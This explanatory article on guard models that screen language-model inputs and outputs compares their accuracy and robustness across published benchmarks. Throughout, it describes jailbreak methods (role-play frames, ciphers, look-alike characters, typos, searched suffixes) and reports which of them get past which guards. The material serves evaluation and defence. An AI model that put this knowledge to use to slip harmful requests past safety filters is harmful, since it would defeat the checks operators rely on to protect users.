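# Guard model strength and robustness to jailbreak attacks

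## What guard models do and how their robustness is measured

A guard model reads the text going into or coming out of a language model, called the target model, and labels it harmful or harmless so that an operator can block the harmful text. Developers train target models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training fails on some inputs, including jailbreaks, which users write specifically to make it fail. A guard model adds a second barrier, which the operator can replace or adjust without retraining the target model.

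Early chat products borrowed their filters from social media moderation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explained that these filters fitted badly because they applied one fixed policy, ran on small models, and treated a user's question and a model's answer as the same kind of text, although users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. The Meta team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and used three quarters of them to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to classify both. Later guard models include Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "guardrail" for any algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to intervene, including hand-written rules.

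Robustness is how well a guard keeps detecting harmful content when someone has altered the input to avoid detection. It seems natural to expect a stronger guard to be more robust. Testing this requires an exact definition of "stronger" and an exact measure of robustness.

### Where the guard stands

An input guard reads the prompt before the target model does. If it blocks the prompt, the target model never runs, which saves time and compute. An output guard reads the answer, usually together with the prompt. It can catch harm that was disguised in the prompt, but it has to wait for the answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran the same guards in both positions and found them consistently slower as output guards. Operators can also use both kinds of guard together.

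The delay in checking outputs depends partly on the guard's design. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores an answer token by token (a word or a piece of one) while the target model is still writing it, so that the operator can cut the answer off midway. Besides prompts and final answers, guards can check the reasoning that newer models write out before answering. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on all three; 14 of them did best on prompts, next best on final answers and worst on reasoning.

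What counts as an error depends on whether a guard checks prompts or answers. When a target model refuses a harmful request, an input guard should flag the request, but an output guard should let the harmless refusal through. A guard's results in one position are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in the other.

### From language model to classifier

A language model continues a text by giving every possible next token a probability. To make a classifier of it, developers put the text in a fixed frame that states the policy and asks for one of two answer words. They then fine-tune the model on labelled examples until the right word tends to come first. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues read its score directly off the probability of that first token. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), asks whether the text violates a policy and compares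 the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.60 over other tokens. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. The team's full formula has two more constants, one that adjusts the contrast between the two words and one that pulls the score towards 0.5, but the team's tests set both to values that reduce the formula to this simple ratio. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) first adds up the probabilities of each answer word's variants, such as different capitalisations, among the 20 most likely tokens. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

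The score is often a poor estimate of the probability that a text is harmful. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that training on a single answer word lets a guard rely on shortcuts, and show that moving one suspicious phrase about credit cards elsewhere in a request can flip the verdict. Their own guard measures how well the text fits each of the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and picks the better fit. The gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy averaged 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two models that reason in writing from whatever policy the operator supplies before they give a label.

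### Filtering and judging

Guard models filter live traffic and judge the results of attack experiments. A live filter must be fast and cheap to run because it reads every message. In experiments, researchers attack a target model, collect its answers, and have a judge model decide which attacks worked. The judge may have been built as a guard or as a general assistant. *ShieldGemma* suggests using its larger versions for judging and its smaller ones for live filtering.

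When a filter misses harmful content, a user receives it, whereas a judge's mistake harms nobody directly but makes the attack's published success rate wrong, along with any ranking of the guards that faced the attack. Judges also differ in strictness. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only at 5, so an answer that helped the attacker somewhat was recorded as a failure.

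### Kinds of attack

- A prefix attack relies on text placed before the content that the guard has to judge. A suffix attack puts the added text after the request, often as a string that an automated search has found.
- Role-play framing presents the request as fiction, or gives the target model a character to play whose rules differ from its own.
- Encoding turns the request into a cipher or another code that the target model may still be able to read.
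- Disguised wording stays in ordinary language and replaces or breaks up the words that would give the request away.
- A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation in which each message looks innocent when read alone.

When measuring guards, it matters just as much whether the attacker has taken the guard into account. A fixed attack is prepared without regard to the guard under test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to it. Wang and colleagues used both. Some of their attacks were ready-made collections, such as 1,000 jailbreak prompts that had circulated in public. They tuned others to a particular target model, but these were also fixed with respect to the guards, because every guard in front of that model faced the same prompts. Three further methods revised their attempts as they went, so each guard faced different text.

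The miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is a lower bound on the miss rate against an attacker who adapts to the guard, because that attacker can still use the fixed attacks. A low miss rate on a fixed set may also mean only that the guard's developers trained it on similar prompts.

### Error rates and the operating point

Two error rates describe a guard's accuracy. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the guard passes as harmless. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. If a guard passes 10 of 200 harmful prompts and flags 30 of 1,000 harmless ones, its miss rate is 5% and its false alarm rate is 3%.

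Neither number means much alone. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is trivial to achieve by itself, by blocking everything or passing everything. Small differences in false alarm rates also matter at high volume. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a defence that checks both prompts and answers. Its false alarm rate on harmless prompts was 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Over a million harmless messages, that would be 16,000 wrongful blocks compared with 1,000.

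Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. A guard's operating point is the share of harmful text it catches and the share of harmless text it flags (its false alarm rate) at a given threshold. Padhi and colleagues compare guards by fixing the false alarm rate at 10%, 1% and 0.1% and measuring the share of harmful items each guard catches. Other measures, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), don't depend on a chosen threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because it measures only ranking, AUC can stay the same while a guard's scores drift and the old threshold stops working. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore reports AUC separately when it tracks small classifiers attached to a model through updates of that model.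 It counts a classifier as damaged when its false alarm rate at the old threshold has at least doubled or has fallen to half or less.

A guard's operating point depends on how it is set up. When Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a single policy, on dangerous content, and a threshold of 0.5, it missed 70% to 74% of harmful items, depending on model size. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the same family produced far more false alarms than misses. The two teams used different test items and probably different policy wording, so either result alone would give a misleading picture of the guard.

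Many comparisons reduce both errors to one figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags, or one minus the miss rate). F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.90 when half the items are harmful, but 0.47 when only 5% are. This makes some results hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that encoding did the most damage of the ten attack strategies in their benchmark. PolyGuard-8B, the best of their guards on prompts, reached an F1 of 29.89% on final answers to encoded prompts, against 84.15% on final answers overall. Some of that drop is surely lost detection. But encoding can also confuse the target model, and if the model then gives fewer harmful answers, F1 falls even if the guard's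 error rates stay the same.

A clean test of robustness compares the guard's miss rate on harmful prompts before and after they are altered, using the same threshold. It should also include harmless prompts altered in the same way, because a guard that flags anything strange will look robust if every strange prompt in the test is harmful.

### Success against a guarded system

An attacker wants harmful content delivered, and for that the guard's mistake is only half of what they need. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the target model's answer is in fact harmful. For a system with an output guard, this gives

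success = P(target model answers harmfully) × P(guard misses, given that answer)

Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from the target model 40% of the time, and the guard misses 5% of such answers. The attack succeeds in 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of attempts. If the same attack also raises the guard's miss rate to 60%, it succeeds in 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of attempts, twelve times as often, although the target model still gives harmful answers 40% of the time.

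The miss rate in the formula must be measured on the answers this attack produces, and it can differ greatly from the miss rate on an ordinary test set. The two factors can also move in opposite directions, because an alteration heavy enough to get past the guard may leave the target model unable to make sense of the request. If harmful answers fall to 5% of attempts and the guard misses 60% of them, the attack succeeds 3% of the time, so the system still stops most attempts even though the guard looks broken when tested alone.

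An input guard acts before the target model, so an attack's chance of success is the chance that the guard passes the prompt times the chance that the model then answers harmfully. Adding an output guard introduces a third factor, the chance that it passes the harmful answer. Error rates from separate tests can't simply be multiplied, because guards with similar training data are likely to miss similar things. Two guards that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25% only if their mistakes were unrelated. A second check can add little. In *GuardrailAgent*'s results for the target model ChatGLM3-6B, the input stage detected 93.1% of jailbreaks, and checking the answers as well raised the overall figure to 93.9%.

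The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt against a whole system succeeds if the system delivers harmful content, while an attempt against a guard alone only has to get the harmful item past the guard. The rate is usually higher for a guard alone because there is no target model to refuse.

### Four meanings of strength

"A stronger guard" can mean a guard that has more parameters, or one built on a model with more general capability, meaning better reasoning and language understanding across many tasks. It can also mean a guard that scores better on ordinary test sets, where the harmful items have not been altered to escape detection, or one whose developers trained it on attacked examples with the correct labels (adversarial training).

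A more capable model is not always a better guard. On Google's own set of test prompts, the smallest ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.825, while OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.810 despite being far more capable in general. The test favoured ShieldGemma because its training followed the same policy as the test labels. Still, specialised training made up for a large difference in general capability, at least on familiar kinds of prompts.

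Measurements of guard models test different senses of strength, so a result about one sense may not hold for the others. Comparisons between published guards usually mix several senses, because a larger guard from another company also has different training data and a different policy. Comparisons within a family mix fewer of them. For example, the three ShieldGemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, share their training data and differ mainly in the size and capability of the underlying model.

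## Fourteen guards compared by size on ordinary harmful content

Parameter count is the easiest measure of guard strength to compare, because developers publish it. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards with 110 million to 20 billion parameters and found no clear relation between a guard's size and the share of harmful content it caught. The three work at Domyn, which had no guard of its own in the test, and published the results at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

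Harsh and colleagues used a test set of 79,331 items from four public datasets, of which 54.7% counted as harmful. They kept only items in eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. HarmBench and StrongREJECT together supplied 257 plain harmful requests, and BeaverTails supplied 11,553 items that human annotators had labelled harmful. The other 67,521 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with toxicity scores from an automated tool called Perspective. The team treated a text from this collection as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5.

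The table ranks the guards by recall (one minus the miss rate). The false alarm rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 46% | 75.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77.3% | 31% | 76.1% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% | 73.4% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 31% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 25% | 72.6% |
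| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 24% | 71.5% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 24% | 69.3% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60.3% | 36% | 63.5% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 58.7% | 54% | 57.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 22% | 60.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% | 58.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 7% | 38.0% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 15.8% | 10% | 25.4% |

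F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 79% and a recall of 33%, which gives an F1 of 47%, while an ordinary average would give 56%. A guard can also get a high F1 without distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones. If it flagged every item in this test set, it would have a precision of 54.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71%, higher than eight of the fourteen guards.

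The correlation between recall and the logarithm of parameter count was 0.21 (p = 0.48). If size had no effect, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about half the time. Harsh and colleagues call the relation "inverse", although their coefficient is positive. Fourteen guards are too few to show whether size and recall are related. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, and leaving out MetaHateBERT, a small classifier built only for hate speech, changes the coefficient to about −0.13.

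Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and its first place depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered its recall to 47%, tenth in the ranking, and its false alarm rate from 46% to about 7%. At that same false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of the harmful items, although it is five times the size of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Harsh and colleagues suggest that developers may give larger guards more cautious thresholds, but on these figures a threshold can't explain the whole difference.

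Much of the harmful content that the two largest guards missed was mild. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of the harmful items and all of the harmless ones, and more than half of its harmful items had toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.6, just above the cutoff. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests and 93% of the StrongREJECT requests, but only 22% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen3Guard caught just 55% of the StrongREJECT requests, while five other guards caught all of them. A test with a larger share of dangerous requests and less swearing would rank these guards differently.

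### Size within a family

The 14 guards came from 14 different families, so the test could not compare different sizes of the same guard. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on their benchmark, TRACE, including five families with several sizes each. The table gives the F1 of the smallest and largest version they tested in each family.

| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
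| Llama Guard 3 | 1B, 8B | 48.4, 73.1 | 52.9, 63.1 | 51.0, 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B | 49.4, 60.5 | 53.9, 59.0 | 50.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 8B | 85.5, 88.4 | 71.8, 75.7 | 81.5, 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B, 8B | 83.5, 91.2 | 65.9, 82.6 | 68.7, 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B, 8B | 88.2, 88.3 | 76.6, 84.3 | 81.7, 86.1 |

The larger version scored higher in all fifteen comparisons, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger underlying model consistently improves detection within a family. The gains vary widely, though. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised YuFeng-XGuard's score by only 0.03 points on prompts, where the small version already did well, but by nearly 8 points on reasoning. The comparison also doesn't purely test ordinary content, because the harmful prompts come from a collection that includes attacked versions.

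Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, make the stronger claim that guard performance is "strongly correlated with model scale". They report that models of up to 4 billion parameters struggle with ambiguity and disguised wording, and that models above 10 billion do better. They are testing their own product, a guard built on a 14-billion-parameter model. They describe it as compressed to 3.3 billion, but their method stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the guard still has 14 billion parameters.

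They describe no experiment that varies size, and their results for other developers' guards support only part of the claim. On prompts in many languages, with "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard's average F1 rose from 77.8 at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.9 at 4 billion and stayed at 84.9 at 8 billion. ShieldGemma gained 6 points on the same prompts between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but only 0.1 on English ones. Size does seem to help across languages, but these figures don't show a change at 10 billion parameters.

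### Small guards that match larger ones

GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, is the smallest guard to compete with much larger ones. It reads the input together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels in a single pass, instead of generating its verdict as text. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), who work at Fastino Labs, the company that built the guard, report in *GLiGuard* that it averaged an F1 of 87.7 across five sets of prompts. The best guard in the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, averaged 89.4. Llama Guard 4 averaged 82.5, and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the largest guard they tested, averaged 69.6. On answers, GLiGuard came second with 82.7, behind the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 84.1.

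These results deserve slightly less weight for two reasons. Zaratiana and colleagues tried four rules for combining GLiGuard's outputs and kept the one with the highest average on the same prompts they used for their reported results, which raised that average from 87.0 to 87.7. Their scores for competing guards also match Wang and Li's to the decimal wherever the test sets overlap. Both teams probably reused published figures, so their comparisons aren't independent measurements of those guards.

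A chip company, Exstill, ran a larger comparison. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested their own guards, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, against four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. These are average F1 scores:

| Guard | Parameters | English prompts | English answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill's smaller guard | 1.7B | 88.0 | 82.6 |
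| Exstill's larger guard | 4B | 88.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 89.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 75.8 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 86.3 | 80.8 |

Llama Guard 4 trailed Exstill's 4-billion-parameter guard by 13 points on English prompts and 15 on English answers. It trailed Qwen3Guard of the same size by slightly more, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Exstill's account of its own product. In the other five languages Llama Guard 4 fell further behind, scoring 56.3 on prompts compared with 87.7 for Exstill's larger guard.

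The scoring favoured guards with a "controversial" label. For each test set, Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted that label as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher F1, and Llama Guard 4 has no such label. Wang and Li's figures allow a rough estimate of the advantage. On their six English prompt sets, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 83.3 or 84.1 when the label is counted the same way throughout, and 87.5 when the better option is chosen for each set. An advantage of three or four points would explain only part of a 13-point gap.

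### What changes along with size

Differences other than size, probably most importantly in training data, can hide a real benefit from size when guards from different developers are compared. Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard both have versions built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 73.1 on prompts, and the Nemotron guard scored 86.0. Because the two guards share the same size and underlying model, the 13-point difference must come from how the companies trained and set them up. It is about as large as the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the 4-billion-parameter guards in Exstill's test.

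The guards' training sets differ widely in size. Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, while PolyGuard's developers used 1.91 million prompt-response pairs. The 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard beat the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma by 23 points on prompts.

The underlying model matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally outperformed guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But most of the Qwen-based guards were also trained on over a million examples, more than any other guard whose training size they list. One of the three models that labelled the test items was also a Qwen model, which may have favoured guards that label content similarly.

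The guards' policies also differ. ShieldGemma's policy covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma caught 96% of the self-harm items but only 14% of the profanity. A guard whose policy permits swearing will appear to miss harm whenever a test labels swearing as harmful, regardless of its size.

A guard's scores also depend on its threshold for flagging content. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested how often guards flagged harmless prompts written to sound harmful. On PHTest, one such set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 23.8%. On a harder set, the rates were 10.6% and 82.2%. Llama Guard 4 therefore misses some harmful content because it has a higher threshold, which also reduces false alarms. An operator who cares most about avoiding false alarms might reasonably prefer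 it, despite its lower F1.

These differences can outweigh the effect of size. Among the six guards with 8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested, F1 on prompts ranged from 70.5 to 91.2, a spread nearly three times what PolyGuard gained on prompts by growing from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. If the largest guards on the market have less suitable training data or more cautious thresholds, size will seem not to help in comparisons across families, even if larger guards do better within every family. Guards in the same family sometimes differ in more than size too. The 1-billion Llama Guard 3, for instance, comes from a later generation of Llama than the 8-billion version. An experiment described later removes these differences by changing only the size of the classifier.

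### General-purpose models as guards

Assistants that were not trained as guards can be used to test general capability separately from specialised training. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised guards on the market with general-purpose models that they asked whether a user's question was harmful. The general-purpose models did much better on a combined score covering 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The title refers to the argument that general methods tend to beat hand-built specialised ones as computing power grows. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting varied misuse requires general capability.

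Mariaccia also worked on a newer benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repeated the content-moderation test five times and reported a 95% interval for every rate. The best specialised guards and the best general-purpose models each detected between 93% and 96% of harmful content, with no significant difference between the two groups and similarly low false alarm rates. The typical specialised guard was about five times faster.

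The two results don't necessarily conflict. The 2025 score included jailbreaks, while the 2026 test found equal detection on content moderation. The specialised guards may also have improved in the year between the tests. General capability could still matter most for inputs that a specialised guard's training data didn't cover, and attackers have good reason to look for those inputs.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls somewhere between the two types, as a specialised guard whose results depend heavily on the operator's written policy. Its F1 on prompts was 38.0 in Harsh and colleagues' test, 87.0 in Wu and colleagues' and 86.3 on English prompts in Exstill's. Much of that spread comes from different test items, but probably not all of it. On requests from HarmBench, Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 81%, while Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an F1 of 100, which requires a recall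 of 100%. The two teams used different selections of requests and supplied the policy in different ways.

Reasoning from a policy didn't make the guard consistently cautious or lenient either. It flagged 90.5% of the harder set of harmless prompts in Exstill's test, the highest rate of any guard there, but had the lowest false alarm rate of the 14 guards tested by Harsh and colleagues. It is also slow. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first to decide what its internal version of the guard should examine.

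### From ordinary accuracy to robustness

A high miss rate on plain harmful requests is enough to show that a guard is weak in practice, because an attacker can always send a request undisguised. Harsh and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard missed 19% of plain HarmBench requests, which therefore needed no jailbreak to get past it.

Good accuracy on ordinary harmful content shows much less about robustness to jailbreaks. The five guards with the highest overall recall in that test each caught 99% or 100% of the HarmBench requests, so these scores don't show which guard would hold up best against disguised versions of those requests. GLiGuard also scored 99.0 on HarmBench, but when Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of its errors, they found that its main weakness on harmful prompts was requests wrapped in role-play or long fictional stories.

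Encoded prompts can even reverse a ranking. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had the best F1 on prompts in the tests by Wu and colleagues, at 91.2, compared with 70.5 for the older Llama Guard 2. On the subset of prompts disguised with ciphers and other codes, PolyGuard fell to 4.6, while Llama Guard 2 fell only to 47.5. Llama Guard 2 may have scored higher simply by flagging nearly everything it couldn't decode, so the result doesn't show that it handles ciphers well. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.3 on the same subset, which is what any guard would score by flagging every prompt if about 31% of them were harmful.

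## Fifteen guards tested on altered and attacked prompts

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured how robust 15 models are to altered wording and jailbreak attacks. They took 100 plainly harmful requests from the public SimpleSafetyTests collection, altered them in more than a hundred ways, and counted how many each model missed. The models had between 1.5 and 9.2 billion parameters. Thirteen were guards, and the other two were Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant with two sets of instructions for classifying prompts.

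Some alterations changed only the wording. Bassani and Sanchez put a typing error in each keyword, camouflaged the keywords (for instance, with look-alike characters), encoded requests with ciphers, or rewrote them by hand in indirect language. They also used four kinds of attack that add text to a request or place it inside other material: 84 jailbreak prompts from public collections, a role-play frame that nests one story inside another, programming tasks that hide the request, and short suffixes found by an automated search.

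Only the suffixes were adaptive attacks, because the search tuned them to the guard being tested; the other attacks were fixed. For fixed attacks with several variants, Bassani and Sanchez also calculated how well an attacker would do by trying every variant on each request, where one success is enough. The "best variant" figures below show these results.

Nine of the models missed at most 3% of the unaltered requests, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which made up 56% of guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face up to February 2025. Llama Guard 3 missed 1% of the unaltered requests, but 20% with the most effective typing error, 32% with the most effective camouflage and 32% when they were phrased in indirect language. A single-token suffix got 54% of the requests past it, and the most effective programming task got 87% through.

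An attacker can gain a lot by trying more than one ready-made jailbreak prompt. Llama Guard 3 missed 10% of requests on average across the 84 prompts, but every one of the 100 requests got past it with at least one prompt. This is roughly the result to expect if each prompt had an independent 10% chance of success, because only about one request in 7,000 would then fail with all 84. An operator who suspends users after a few flagged messages could prevent most of those attempts, but the test covered only the guards.

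### Why the test included harmless prompts

Bassani and Sanchez applied most of the same alterations to 100 harmless prompts, which exposes any guard that simply flags whatever looks odd.

Youden's index measures how well a guard separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the percentage of harmful prompts the guard catches minus the percentage of harmless prompts it flags. A perfect guard scores 100 points, and one that flags prompts at random scores about zero, however many it flags.

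When Bassani and Sanchez encoded prompts in Morse code, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3 flagged all of them, harmful and harmless, and the 8-billion-parameter version flagged none. Neither could read Morse code, so both score zero, though the smaller guard would look far more robust if only the harmful prompts were counted. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 did worse, flagging 70% of the harmful prompts and 94% of the harmless ones.

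Bassani and Sanchez conclude that guards can't decode encoded requests, although many general-purpose models can. Any guard that passes text it can't decode could therefore let a harmful request reach a model that can. An operator could block all encoded text, which would have little downside for many products.

### Granite Guardian's low miss rates

On miss rates alone, IBM's Granite Guardian was by far the most robust guard in the study. Bassani and Sanchez tested versions 3 and 3.1, each in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters. None of the four models missed more than 7% of requests with typing errors or camouflaged keywords, even with the most effective variant. The other eleven models missed 20% to 56% of requests with the most effective typing error.

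Much of this advantage came from false alarms. Depending on the kind of typing error, the four Granite guards flagged between 7% and 62% of the harmless prompts, while no other model flagged more than 3%. With look-alike characters, the Granite guards flagged at least 92% of the harmless prompts. The larger Granite Guardian 3 caught every harmful prompt altered this way but scored only 8 points on Youden's index. Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, missed 10% of the harmful prompts but flagged only 21% of the harmless ones, for a score of 69, so it was much better at telling the two apart.

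The results are less one-sided for milder alterations. When a typing error dropped a letter from each keyword, the larger Granite Guardian 3 missed 1% of harmful prompts and flagged 7% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 missed 11% and flagged none. They scored 92 and 89, so they separated the prompts about equally well but at different operating points. The better choice depends on how much an operator minds blocking harmless prompts that contain typos.

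Granite Guardian also missed only 3% to 9% of the requests in indirect language, compared with 21% to 51% for the other guards. Those requests were in well-formed English, so a tendency to flag odd spelling can't explain the result. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that IBM's training may have been better. However, they had no indirectly worded harmless prompts for comparison, and a guard that readily flags sensitive topics in general would also do well on this test.

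The role-play results raise a different doubt, about whether a low miss rate shows that a guard can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. All four Granite guards missed at most 2% of the harmful requests inside the nested stories, but three of them also flagged at least 92% of the harmless requests in the same stories. Results for the fourth, the larger Granite Guardian 3.1, varied by setting. In a science-fiction scene it missed 2% of harmful requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones, but in two other settings it flagged every harmless request.

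Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the role-play frame while keeping its logic. The most effective rewording now got 29% to 98% of the requests past the four Granite guards. Developers have reported training only two of the guards, Granite Guardian and MD-Judge, on attacked prompts, and Bassani and Sanchez infer that Granite Guardian may have learned this particular attack or a similar one. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar drop when ten guards faced unfamiliar prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024) attributes such failures to developers fitting their defences to a narrow range of jailbreaks.

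The new wording may also have been a stronger attack than the original. It raised the best-variant miss rate of 14 of the 15 models, including several with no reported training on attacks. Llama Guard 3's rate rose from 15% to 68%. Some of Granite Guardian's loss would probably have happened even if IBM had never trained it on the original frame, but the experiment can't show how much.

MD-Judge is the clearest example of a guard whose robustness comes with many false alarms. It caught every harmful request placed in the 84 ready-made jailbreak prompts, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests placed in the same prompts. Bassani and Sanchez point out that some jailbreak prompts may be harmful in themselves, which would make flagging them reasonable whatever request they contain. An operator who wants to stop people from using jailbreak prompts at all might accept this behaviour. But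 it shows that the guard has learned to recognise the jailbreak prompts themselves, which an attacker can replace.

### Larger and smaller versions of the same guard

Four pairs of guards in the study differ mainly in size. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each guard missed, with the smaller version first. Where an alteration had several variants, the figures are for the best one.

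| Harmful requests | Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | Granite Guardian 3 (2B, 8B) | Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3, 1 | 26, 28 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Typing errors | 44, 20 | 56, 48 | 0, 2 | 1, 5 |
| Camouflaged keywords | 50, 32 | 64, 64 | 0, 2 | 7, 4 |
| Indirect language | 34, 32 | 51, 49 | 3, 7 | 9, 6 |
| Role-play, original | 62, 15 | 27, 33 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
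| Role-play, reworded | 100, 68 | 87, 80 | 98, 29 | 51, 52 |
| Programming tasks | 38, 87 | 100, 93 | 84, 74 | 100, 100 |
| One-token suffix | 44, 54 | 53, 61 | 41, 32 | 8, 13 |
| Two-token suffix | 88, 95 | 77, 87 | 98, 77 | 40, 56 |
| Four-token suffix | 100, 100 | 93, 97 | 100, 97 | 93, 98 |

Larger models did much better in some of these tests. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed fewer than half as many requests with typing errors as the smaller one, and about a quarter as many in the original role-play. On the reworded role-play, the larger Granite Guardian 3 missed 29% of requests, while the smaller one missed nearly all of them. The same increase in size did not help Granite Guardian 3.1 on that attack, and size made little difference for ShieldGemma in any of the tests.

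Each figure in the table is based on only 100 requests, so small differences could easily be chance. When two guards each miss about half, this applies to any gap of less than 14 points. With a one-token suffix, none of the four differences between larger and smaller versions is large enough to stand out. The larger version missed more in three families and less in one, which is better read as no reliable benefit from size than as evidence of harm. With two tokens, two of the differences are too large to dismiss, but the larger version did better in Granite Guardian 3 and worse in Granite Guardian 3.1.

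With four tokens, all eight guards missed at least 93% of requests. The lowest miss rate among the 15 models was 81%, for a guard that NVIDIA had built from the original Llama Guard. IBM had trained Granite Guardian on suffixes from the same search method. That training may have made the attack slightly harder, since a one-token suffix got only 8% and 13% of requests past the two 3.1 guards, compared with an average of 44.5% for all 15 models, but the advantage was gone at four tokens. A search with access to the guard itself finds weaknesses in guards of any size, for reasons discussed later.

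The larger Llama Guard 3 did better overall on programming tasks than the smaller one, scoring 50 points on Youden's index against 25, although the row for those tasks shows it missing more harmful requests. Averaged over the eight variants of the attack, the smaller guard missed 7% of harmful requests but flagged 68% of harmless ones, while the larger guard missed 49% and flagged fewer than 1%.

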